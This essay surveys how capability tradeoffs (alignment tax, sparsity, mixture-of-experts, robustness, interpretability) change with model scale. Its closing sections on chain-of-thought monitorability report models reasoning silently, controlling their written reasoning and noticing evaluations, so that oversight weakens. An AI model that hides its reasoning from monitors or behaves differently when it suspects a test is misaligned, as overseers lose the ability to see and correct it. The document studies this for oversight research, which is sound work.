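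The main ParityTransformer passes only 48 features to each MLP. If larger models need to combine more features at each position in the text, this limit would hurt their performance more, and the tax could stop falling as models grow.

In the sparsest models that Korznikov and colleagues trained, so many neurons died at the largest width that the last doubling of width increased the number of working neurons by only a factor of 1.6. If loss depends on the number of working neurons rather than the total, that doubling would lower it by about 1.8 per cent instead of the 2.6 per cent in their fitted law. Researchers could use the team's released models to check which number the loss depends on.

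The curve could also bend towards better interpretability. In the weight-sparse models, some neurons in the more complex circuits still take part in several unrelated tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest this might stop if the networks were much wider, with millions of units per layer, as in typical sparse autoencoders, instead of thousands. In that case, extrapolating from the small models would underestimate how readable the design eventually becomes. But they also think a little superposition may always be useful to a network, which would leave some neurons with mixed meanings at any width.

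## When have tradeoffs shrunk or reversed as models grew?

Researchers have also used small models to measure the capability lost in gaining properties other than interpretability. Some of those losses disappeared in larger models, and one forecast that an advantage would disappear now looks wrong. The reasons differ from case to case, and only reasons that also apply to an interpretable design could justify expecting its capability loss to shrink.

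### The alignment tax

Making a language model helpful and harmless can make it worse at other things, a loss that researchers call the *alignment tax*. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic measured this tax for a simple method, which was to put a 4,600-word prompt of 14 exemplary conversations before each test question. They compared seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt made the small models significantly worse and the 13-billion and 52-billion models better. The team suspected that the prompt confused the small models. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly reduced accuracy, with no clear trend across model sizes.

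In a second Anthropic study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues changed the models themselves by training them on human preferences. People compared pairs of replies, a second network called a preference model learned to predict their choices, and the language model learned to write replies that the preference model scored highly. Averaged over seven tests of knowledge and language, this training lowered the smaller models' scores. At 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, it raised scores when the models answered without worked examples and left them about the same when they had examples. On a Python test, the training also lowered scores for smaller models and raised them for larger ones. Bai and colleagues warn that extrapolating from alignment work on small models alone could be misleading.

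Larger preference models also handled conflicting goals better. When the team gave harmlessness ten times the weight in training, accuracy at predicting which reply people found more helpful fell by 7.4 per cent for the model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5 per cent for the one with 52 billion.

Size may not be the whole explanation. The human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it resembled text that the large models would write anyway, which Bai and colleagues mention as a possible reason for the difference. The training also probably made the coding models better at following instructions, which could hide some loss of coding ability in their scores. A coding model without this training did slightly better than the trained ones when given a suitable prompt.

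The tax has also appeared in larger and more recent models. Canale (2026) recounts in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* that OpenAI's InstructGPT got worse on some public tests, and that mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the training greatly reduced the decline. InstructGPT used larger models than Anthropic's, so size alone did not remove the tax. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found it in *Safety Tax* for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Safety training restored these models' safety but made them worse at reasoning.

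The tax can also differ widely between models of the same size. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) gives scores for two models with the strength of alignment set to 0 and to 2:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 57.0 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 65.5 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 59.8 → 60.0 | 71.4 → 69.3 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 54.3 → 61.1 | 56.4 → 61.1 |

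Qwen and Llama are both below the 13 billion parameters at which the performance loss Anthropic measured disappeared, so they don't contradict that result. But Qwen's loss in mathematics is about seven times Llama's, and model size can't explain the difference.

The training data may explain some of it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that safety examples written by people or other models give a poor tradeoff, and rewrites them to resemble the trained model's own output. This fits the suspicion about the 52-billion-parameter feedback. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) instead adds synthetic documents to the pretraining data and reports a marginal effect on general capabilities. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) still treats the safety tax on reasoning as a problem to solve.

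### Speech and text in one model

A model that learns two kinds of data can do worse on them than two separate models that each learn one. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, studied this competition in more than 250 training runs on text, speech, images, code and other data. They fitted the loss of a model trained on equal amounts of two kinds of data as

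L = (average of the two separate losses) − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the total number of tokens. C is the *synergy*, the most the model can gain from information the two kinds of data share. The last two terms are the penalty from competition, which shrinks as the model and its data grow. The mixed model does better once C exceeds this penalty.

For example, suppose synergy lowers the loss by 0.05 nats at every scale, while competition raises it by 0.20 nats in a small model, an effect that halves with every tenfold increase in scale. The mixed model's loss is then 0.15 nats higher than that of the separate models at the small scale, equal at 100 times that scale, and 0.025 nats lower at 1,000 times.

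Aghajanyan and colleagues used models with up to 6.7 billion parameters to forecast that speech and text would stop competing in a model trained on both at 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens. They then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it did better than separate speech and text models.

This is a real test of a forecast reversal, but the large model had only 4.5 times as many parameters as the largest in the fit, and the test covered only one of seven pairs. The formula also guaranteed a reversal at some point because, as *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) explains, constant synergy always eventually outweighs shrinking competition. The data determined where that point would fall, but a formula with some permanent competition might have fitted the small models just as well.

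*Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* also describes a later study by Shukor and colleagues, who trained 457 models on images and text. Designs that combine images and text from the start did better in small models, but the designs differed little in large ones.

### The mixture-of-experts forecast

A mixture-of-experts model routes each token through only one or a few of its sub-networks, called experts, so it has far more parameters than it uses on any one token. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) trained 168 models at DeepMind, including dense ones, to measure how the benefit of routing changes with model size. Routing helped at every size they tried, but less as models grew.

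Their basic formula, before a correction for very low and very high numbers of experts, is

log L = a·log N + b·log E + c·log N·log E + d

E is the number of experts and N is the number of parameters that one token uses. With N fixed, the loss is proportional to E raised to the power b + c·log N. For the best of three routing methods, b was −0.108 and c was 0.009, which gives these values:

| Parameters used per token | Exponent of E | Fall in loss when experts double |
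|---|---|---|
| 100 million | −0.036 | 2.5% |
| 1 billion | −0.027 | 1.9% |
| 10 billion | −0.018 | 1.2% |
| 100 billion | −0.009 | 0.6% |
| 1 trillion | 0 | none |

Using unrounded constants, Clark and colleagues estimate that the advantage ends at 937 billion parameters for this method, and at 85 billion and 83 billion for the other two. These estimates are sensitive to small changes in the constants. Values of c from 0.0085 to 0.0095 all round to 0.009, but across that range the cutoff for the best method falls from about 5 trillion parameters to 230 billion.

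Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. They noted that the cutoffs applied only to that amount of text and should rise with more. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares six scaling laws for mixture-of-experts models, and theirs is the only one without a term for training data.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, varied the amount of training text from 16 billion to 130 billion tokens and split each expert into as many as 16 smaller ones. Using the best settings for each amount of compute, they reached the opposite conclusion, that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models grows with scale. A mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 operations would match a dense model trained with 20 times as many, and the factor would exceed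 40 beyond 10^25 operations.

Their constants don't support their explanation that dense models suffer less when a fixed token count leaves very large models badly undertrained. At 130 billion tokens, the loss attributed to limited data is 1.04 nats for dense models and 0.72 for mixtures of experts, a difference of 0.32. The terms for model size give the dense model an advantage of at most about 0.05 nats when both use the same number of parameters per token. Under this law, the mixture of experts therefore has the lower loss at every size, even with the token count fixed.

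The shape of Clark and colleagues' formula may matter at least as much. The exponent in the table changes by the same amount with every tenfold increase in size, so an advantage that shrinks at all must eventually reach zero and reverse. An advantage that shrank ever more slowly could look much the same over the measured sizes but never reverse. Fitting a straight line to a shrinking interpretability tax carries the same risk in the other direction, because the line will eventually predict that the readable model overtakes the dense one.

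The new forecast is also an extrapolation. Krajewski and colleagues' mixture-of-experts models had at most 3.7 billion parameters in total, with fewer than 100 million used for each token. Their largest runs therefore took somewhat less than 10^20 operations, and the 40-fold saving is forecast for runs with about 100,000 times as much compute. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) cites later experiments with more than 50 billion parameters in which mixtures of experts matched or beat dense models for the same compute or less. Clark and colleagues' law for their best method also predicts that mixtures of experts are ahead at that size, so these results don't show which forecast is more accurate.

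### Architectures that change rank

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared the ordinary transformer with a range of alternatives, training more than 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. Two of the alternatives are the Evolved Transformer, which an automated search designed, and a version with gated layers. These are their scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests:

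| Size (parameters in the ordinary model) | Ordinary | Evolved | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (16 million) | 56.9 | 57.1 | 57.0 |
| Small (60 million) | 65.3 | 66.2 | 67.4 |
| Base (223 million) | 74.0 | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Large (738 million) | 78.3 | 77.1 | 74.3 |
| XL (2.9 billion) | 81.5 | 78.3 | 82.9 |

The Evolved Transformer is slightly ahead at the two smallest sizes and behind at the other three, so a team that had stopped at 60 million parameters would have picked the wrong design. The gated version falls four points behind at the Large size but is ahead again at XL. That drop looks more like chance or poor tuning than an effect of scale.

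Scaling a model up badly can also produce a false trend. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, had a lower loss than the ordinary transformer up to the Large size but a higher loss at XL. Tay and colleagues say they scaled up the largest Switch model badly, and they advise against treating its result as the design's full potential.

The study also shows that a new design can match the ordinary transformer's loss without matching its abilities. The largest MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention in part of the network with a simpler way of mixing tokens, reached a loss of 1.61 nats, the same as the Large ordinary transformer. After further training on the test tasks, the Mixer scored 58.9 on SuperGLUE and the transformer scored 78.3. Both were pretrained on the same text, so this is a counterexample to Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that models with the same data and loss have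 about the same capabilities. An interpretable design that restricts how information moves between tokens could have the same problem, and measuring the tax in nats would not reveal it.

### A cost that persisted: adversarial robustness

An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing each pixel by an amount too small for people to notice. The standard defence, adversarial training, alters the training images in this way and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Researchers have worked on the problem for years using CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, but models are still less accurate under attack than on unaltered images. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that the best accuracy under attack rose from 44 to 71 per cent in six years, and that extra compute improves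 adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted scaling laws to models with 6 million to 316 million parameters and used them to train a better model. It classified 74 per cent of images correctly under attack, while the best ordinary classifiers get nearly 100 per cent of unaltered images right. The fitted curves level off near 90 per cent, and reaching human performance would take about 10^30 operations. That estimate extrapolates nearly nine orders of magnitude beyond their best model, so it is better evidence of how slow the measured progress is than of how much computation the task would really take.

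Part of the gap comes from the test itself. In a small human study, Bartoldson and colleagues found that about 10 per cent of the attacked images no longer looked like their original class, so human accuracy also levels off near 90 per cent. The best model is therefore about 16 points short of a realistic target, rather than 26 points short of 100 per cent. Strictly, the tradeoff is the clean accuracy a model gives up to become robust, which is different from the gap between its accuracy on clean and attacked images.

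Other measures of robustness do improve with size. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 vision models and found that a tenfold increase in parameters cut the attack success rate by 13.4 per cent on average, and a tenfold increase in data cut it by 3.2 per cent. The attacks used random noise, masks and other changes that an attacker can make without access to the model's internals. These are easier to resist than the optimised attacks on CIFAR-10.

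Canale reanalysed public data on Pythia models used as text classifiers and found that the compute needed to keep attacks below a 10 per cent success rate grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60. A model ten times larger thus needs about four times as much compute for its defence. Pretraining compute grows faster than that, so defence takes less compute relative to pretraining as models grow. However, the study that produced the data found that attackers gained more from scaling up than defenders did.

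### Which of these causes apply to interpretable models?

**A fixed overhead takes up a smaller share of a larger model.** This cause clearly applies to concept layers, because the module in Steerling-8B's family has a library of fixed size. It may also apply to the ParityTransformer, whose extra time per token fell from 47 to 22 per cent between its two sizes. It doesn't apply to the hardware penalty for weight sparsity, which grows with the network, or to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where attacking the images typically makes each training step take about nine times as much compute, whatever the size of the model.

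**A larger model may have spare capacity for an extra demand.** This is the most likely explanation for why speech and text stopped competing. Bai and colleagues point out that larger models forget less of what they know when they learn something new, so spare capacity may also have reduced the alignment tax. Weight-sparse models seem to benefit from extra capacity too, since widening them improved both loss and circuit size. But a dense model of the same size has the same capacity and no restriction on how to use it. Spare capacity could therefore bring the loss penalty for sparsity close to zero in nats without making the sparse model better than the dense one.

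For a tradeoff to reverse rather than just shrink, something has to improve the model. Human feedback did so by teaching large models to follow instructions, and training on speech and text together can do so because each contains information about the other. Unlike sparsity, concept labels give a model new information, so a concept layer might help a model that has little text to learn from, but that benefit should fade as the training data grow.

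**The small-scale comparison may be faulty.** Both families of sparse models are vulnerable to this problem, as the routed models were. Mack and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues used the same amount of training text at every model size, and correcting the comparison could move the forecast in either direction. The Guide Labs fits varied parameters and tokens separately, but they have a different problem because the concept module's overhead shrinks as models grow.

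A tax can also have several parts that scale differently. Canale proves that if a total cost is a sum of power laws with different exponents, a fit to small models underestimates how fast the cost grows in large ones. Suppose one part of an interpretability tax starts at 10 per cent of the training budget and shrinks as the square root of scale, while another starts at 0.1 per cent and grows as scale to the power 0.2:

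| Relative scale | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total tax (% of budget) | 10.1 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

Experiments over the first three orders of magnitude would show the tax clearly vanishing, even though it rises later. For a concept layer, the tax from the fixed library could shrink while the tax from the extra concepts that a more capable model needs grows. Canale saw something similar in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The compute needed to correct false answers hardly changed over the whole range, but its growth from one model size to the next sped up towards the largest models.

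### Why these cases give no base rate

These examples don't show that most tradeoffs disappear with scale. People remember the alignment tax because its reversal was surprising and useful, whereas tradeoffs that stay the same are less interesting to publish. If a design's tradeoff is too severe in small models, its developers usually drop it, and nobody learns how severe it would have been at a thousand times the size. A fair estimate would take every tradeoff that researchers measured on small models in some period, including those of abandoned designs, and measure it again on larger models.

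The comparison by Tay and colleagues comes closest, because it ran the same tests on a broad set of known architectures. They fitted a slope for how quickly each design's pretraining performance improved with compute. The ordinary transformer had a slope of 0.54, and all ten alternatives had lower ones, from 0.50 down to 0.08. That result probably overstates the ordinary transformer's advantage, since researchers have worked far more on scaling it, but interpretable designs have also had less of that work.

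## What has been measured on frontier models themselves?

No interpretable-by-design language model of frontier size is publicly known, so nobody can yet check the tradeoff curves at that scale. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary frontier models. Researchers have trained separate networks to translate these models' activations into readable features, and measured how much of the models' ability remains after the translation. Laboratories also measure how much a model's written reasoning reveals about its behaviour, and have compared successive frontier models on this.

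### Running GPT-4 on readable features

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on GPT-4 and on smaller models of the same design. Their largest SAE has 16 million features and takes its input from a single point, five-sixths of the way through GPT-4's layers. It processes each token in three steps:

1. It reads the list of activations at that point and computes a strength for every feature.
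2. It keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero.
3. It multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its strength and adds the results, which gives an approximate copy of the original list.

To find out what was missing from the copy, the team replaced the original activations with the copy and ran GPT-4's remaining layers on it. The loss rises because the copy lacks some information that those layers use to make predictions.

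The size of the rise is hard to judge in nats. Earlier studies compared it with the damage from setting all the activations to zero, which is a very low bar. If a model's loss is 2.0 nats normally, 12.0 with the activations at zero and 2.18 with the SAE's copy, the SAE recovers 9.82 of the 10 nats, or 98.2 per cent. The 16-million-feature SAE has this score, but Gao and colleagues found that an ordinary model would need only 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute to match GPT-4's loss with the SAE in place.

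A tenfold penalty is close to the ParityTransformer's tax of 8 to 14, but that tax comes from training, whereas GPT-4 keeps its full ability when it runs without the SAE. The factor of ten therefore measures how much of GPT-4 the features fail to capture, and it covers only one point in the network. Replacing the activations at every layer would probably increase the penalty.

The figure is also calculated as if every feature were readable, but many were not. OpenAI acknowledges in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) that many features activated with no clear pattern, or on text unrelated to the concept they usually seemed to represent. Gao and colleagues found this problem especially in GPT-4.

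A stricter test would run the model using only what people can explain. The team tried this on GPT-2 small by describing each feature as a set of short word patterns and predicting its strength from them. The model then did better than one relying only on explanations of word pairs, which is a modest standard. The team reports no such result for GPT-4.

### How large an autoencoder does a larger model need?

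SAEs have scaling laws of their own. Gao and colleagues measured the error in the copy as a share of the error from always guessing the average activations, so 0 is a perfect copy and 1 is no better than the average. For SAEs trained on GPT-4 until they stopped improving, they fitted

E = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Here n is the total number of features and k is the number active on each token. The second term is a floor that doesn't depend on n. With k = 32, the formula is about 1.49·n^(−0.163) + 0.20. The SAEs in this fit had fewer than about a million features, so the last three columns below are extrapolations.

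| Active features per token | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 16 million | n = 1 billion | Fitted floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Going from 16 million features to a billion would remove only about a sixth of the remaining error at k = 32. Most of the rest is the floor, which adding features would not reduce. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor and suggest that the activations may contain structure that a sum of a few features can't express, or unstructured noise.

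A separate fit of error against the compute used to train the SAE also has a floor: E = 0.09 + 0.056·C^(−0.084), where C is that compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Under this fit, an SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4 (C = 1) would still have an error of about 0.15, although this extrapolates far beyond the runs in the fit.

Neither floor can be a true limit. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reproduce any activation perfectly with a single active feature, by having one feature for every possible activation. Such a dictionary would explain nothing. So if SAEs keep growing, their error must eventually fall below the floors, and a low error would then no longer be a sign of readability. The floors are useful for describing SAEs near the measured sizes, but we can't use them to determine how much of GPT-4 is explainable in principle.

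Improving the copy takes a lot of compute in any case. By the fitted formula, halving the part of the error above the floor takes about 71 times as many features when k is 32. The number of training tokens an SAE needed before it stopped improving grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features, so the larger SAE would need about 16 times as many tokens. If compute per token grows in proportion to the number of features, total training compute rises by a factor of more than 1,000.

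Over a hundredfold increase in features, extrapolating with the exponent from GPT-2 small (0.6) would have underestimated the tokens needed for GPT-4 by about a fifth, which is a small error for such a large change of model. The number of features is harder to forecast. With k fixed at 32, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger SAEs to reach the same error, and the error also fell more slowly as features were added. If a small model's error fell with an exponent of 0.20, halving its reducible error would take 32 times as many features, compared with 71 times for GPT-4. Applying the small model's exponent to GPT-4 would therefore underestimate the increase in features needed, and the underestimate would grow as the target error got lower.

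There is a theoretical reason to expect large dictionaries. Mack and colleagues cite an analysis finding that a dense MLP can compute with up to about d² features, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the length of the activation list. This upper bound is about 4 million for a list of 2,048 numbers and 270 million for one of 16,384, though a trained layer may use far fewer. OpenAI estimated in 2024 that mapping all the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features.

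### What larger autoencoders missed in Claude

Anthropic published a similar study of Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, using SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. These sizes overstate the number of working features, because about 2 per cent were dead in the smallest SAE, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. The rates in the two larger SAEs would have been hard to predict from the smallest.

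OpenAI's training method largely fixed the problem of dead features. Gao and colleagues found up to 90 per cent dead features without countermeasures, but only 7 per cent in their 16-million-feature SAE. That leaves about 15 million working features, more than the 12 million in Anthropic's nominally larger SAE. The rise in dead features was therefore a fault of the training recipe that only showed up at scale. Extrapolating that rise as a law would have been a mistake, as would extrapolating from the 2 per cent.

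Anthropic's sparse autoencoders (SAEs) left up to 35 per cent of the variation in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations unexplained. Some concepts also had no feature at all. The model could name all the boroughs of London, but Anthropic found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest SAE. Whether a concept got its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training data. As a rough rule, an SAE needed about as many live features as the average number of tokens between a concept's appearances, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need around a billion live features.

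This is especially a problem for safety research, because the most concerning behaviours may be rare. A larger SAE captures rarer concepts, but a more capable model also represents more of them. The number of features could therefore rise while the share of concepts that have a feature falls, much as the number of recurring neurons rose in ordinary models while their share fell.

### Circuit tracing

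Finding features at one point in a model doesn't show how the model computes or uses them. In March 2025, Anthropic studied this with a method called *circuit tracing*, which it applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model. The researchers trained a *transcoder*, which is related to the SAE but imitates what the MLPs compute instead of copying their activations. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to all the later ones. For a given prompt, the method produces a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer, with extra nodes for the part of the computation that the transcoder got wrong.

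Researchers could follow some of these graphs from start to finish. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, then combined them with features for "capital" to reach Austin. The researchers confirmed the intermediate step by swapping in features for another state, which changed the answer to that state's capital.

The researchers judged that they got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs captured only a small part of the model's computation. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

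That figure is often the most concrete indication available of how much of a production model people can explain, but it is a poor basis for a forecast. The prompts were not a random sample of what users ask. Nobody has published the same share for models of different sizes, judged by the same people with the same effort, so we can't tell whether it rises or falls with scale.

Later work has not closed the gap. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still discuss dead features and features that change with the random seed as failure modes of SAEs, and list scalability among the open problems. They warn that the gap between what models can do and how well people understand them "risks widening" as models grow. The results above make that a reasonable expectation, but they present it as a risk, not a measured trend.

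### Readable reasoning

Most frontier models are reasoning models. Their written working, called the *chain of thought*, is their most readable part because anyone can follow it without special tools. It is useful for oversight only if it contains the reasoning that leads to the model's actions. Researchers call a model *monitorable* to the extent that an observer can tell what it is doing, such as whether it is about to cause harm.

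In an early comparison from 2023, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much models of different sizes rely on their written reasoning. They asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a chain of thought. If a model nearly always gives the same answer both ways, it probably isn't relying on what it writes. On most of the tasks, larger models relied on their written reasoning less.

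However, a 13-billion-parameter model often depended on its reasoning more than both smaller and larger models did. The smallest models couldn't use a chain of thought well, and the largest often didn't need one. A team that tested models only up to 13 billion parameters could have concluded that reasoning becomes more faithful with scale.

The test also can't distinguish unfaithful reasoning from unnecessary reasoning. A large model can answer 7 × 8 correctly whether or not it writes out the steps, and the steps may still describe its method correctly. The test measures how hard a question has to be before the model needs to write out steps to answer it.

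### Harder problems without written steps

Researchers have since used that threshold as a measure itself. A model that can't solve a problem internally must write out at least some of its reasoning, where a monitor can see it. As the threshold rises, fewer tasks require visible reasoning.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before their release, has measured how difficult a mathematics problem models can solve without writing any steps. It rates each problem by how long a strong competition student would take. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model tested. The times are estimates, so the nearly sevenfold increase is approximate, but errors in timing students are unlikely to account for all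 of it.

Part of the rise comes from better pretraining. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. (Perplexity is e raised to the pretraining loss in nats, so a loss of 2.0 is a perplexity of about 7.4, and a loss of 1.9 is about 6.7.) In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for a strong correlation and asks all frontier labs to publish their own figures.

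This is about as close as ordinary frontier models come to having a capability-interpretability tradeoff curve. Capability is measured by pretraining loss, as usual, and readability tends to get worse as loss falls. This relationship also suggests a way to forecast readability in two steps, as Meta did for benchmark scores. A laboratory could predict the next model's loss from smaller runs, then use data from earlier models to estimate how well a model with that loss can reason without writing. The first step has a good record. The second relies on a correlation among models that also differ in their data and later training, so it could fail for a model trained in a new way.

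A change of architecture could break the extrapolation too. OpenAI found that some architectural changes also improve unwritten reasoning, and draganover cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a *looped transformer*, which passes activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. An ordinary 100-layer model can perform at most 100 layers' worth of sequential steps before producing a token. Looping through those layers three times would allow 300. If the report is right, some of the jump from 6 to 40 minutes may come from the loop. A curve fitted to any number of models without loops could not have predicted that part.

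### Control over the chain of thought

Readable reasoning is also less informative if a model can shape it at will. Researchers test this by telling a model to leave something out of its chain of thought, or to write it in a certain way, and checking whether it complies. Evidence on how this ability changes with training is less consistent than evidence on unwritten reasoning.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little control over their chains of thought. In two families of open-weight models, control increased with model size, though the increase tapered off, and control decreased with more post-training (the stages after pretraining). Extrapolating these results would have been reassuring, because laboratories were putting more and more compute into post-training.

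Eight months later, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning, a major part of post-training, can increase control, and so can training on text written by other models. This result and the earlier one may both be correct, since the models differed and reinforcement learning can reward very different things. That means the amount of post-training is the wrong variable for the horizontal axis. A forecaster would need to know what the training rewarded, which laboratories seldom publish in detail.

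AISI's tests agree with the less reassuring result. 凤凰网 reports that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when explicitly told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often anything similar happens in normal use.

### How fast is readability declining?

Both of these abilities are only proxies, as OpenAI acknowledges. A model that can solve a problem silently might still write out its reasoning. Direct tests check whether a model's chain of thought reveals misbehaviour when it occurs, and their results point the same way. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a forum post from September 2026, quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports lower monitorability than for earlier models on the company's standard tests. 凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind also found a decline for Gemini 4 Argon.

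These tests have a weakness that grows with capability. A model may write differently when it suspects a test, so the trend in test results can differ in either direction from the trend in ordinary use. In 96 per cent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Comparing it with a model that rarely does so is not quite like for like.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

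In May 2026, AISI also published a forecast of how oversight was likely to erode unless developers intervened, and it then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of new models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI had predicted the direction correctly seven months ahead, on models that were already near the frontier, but had underestimated how fast some of the properties would weaken.
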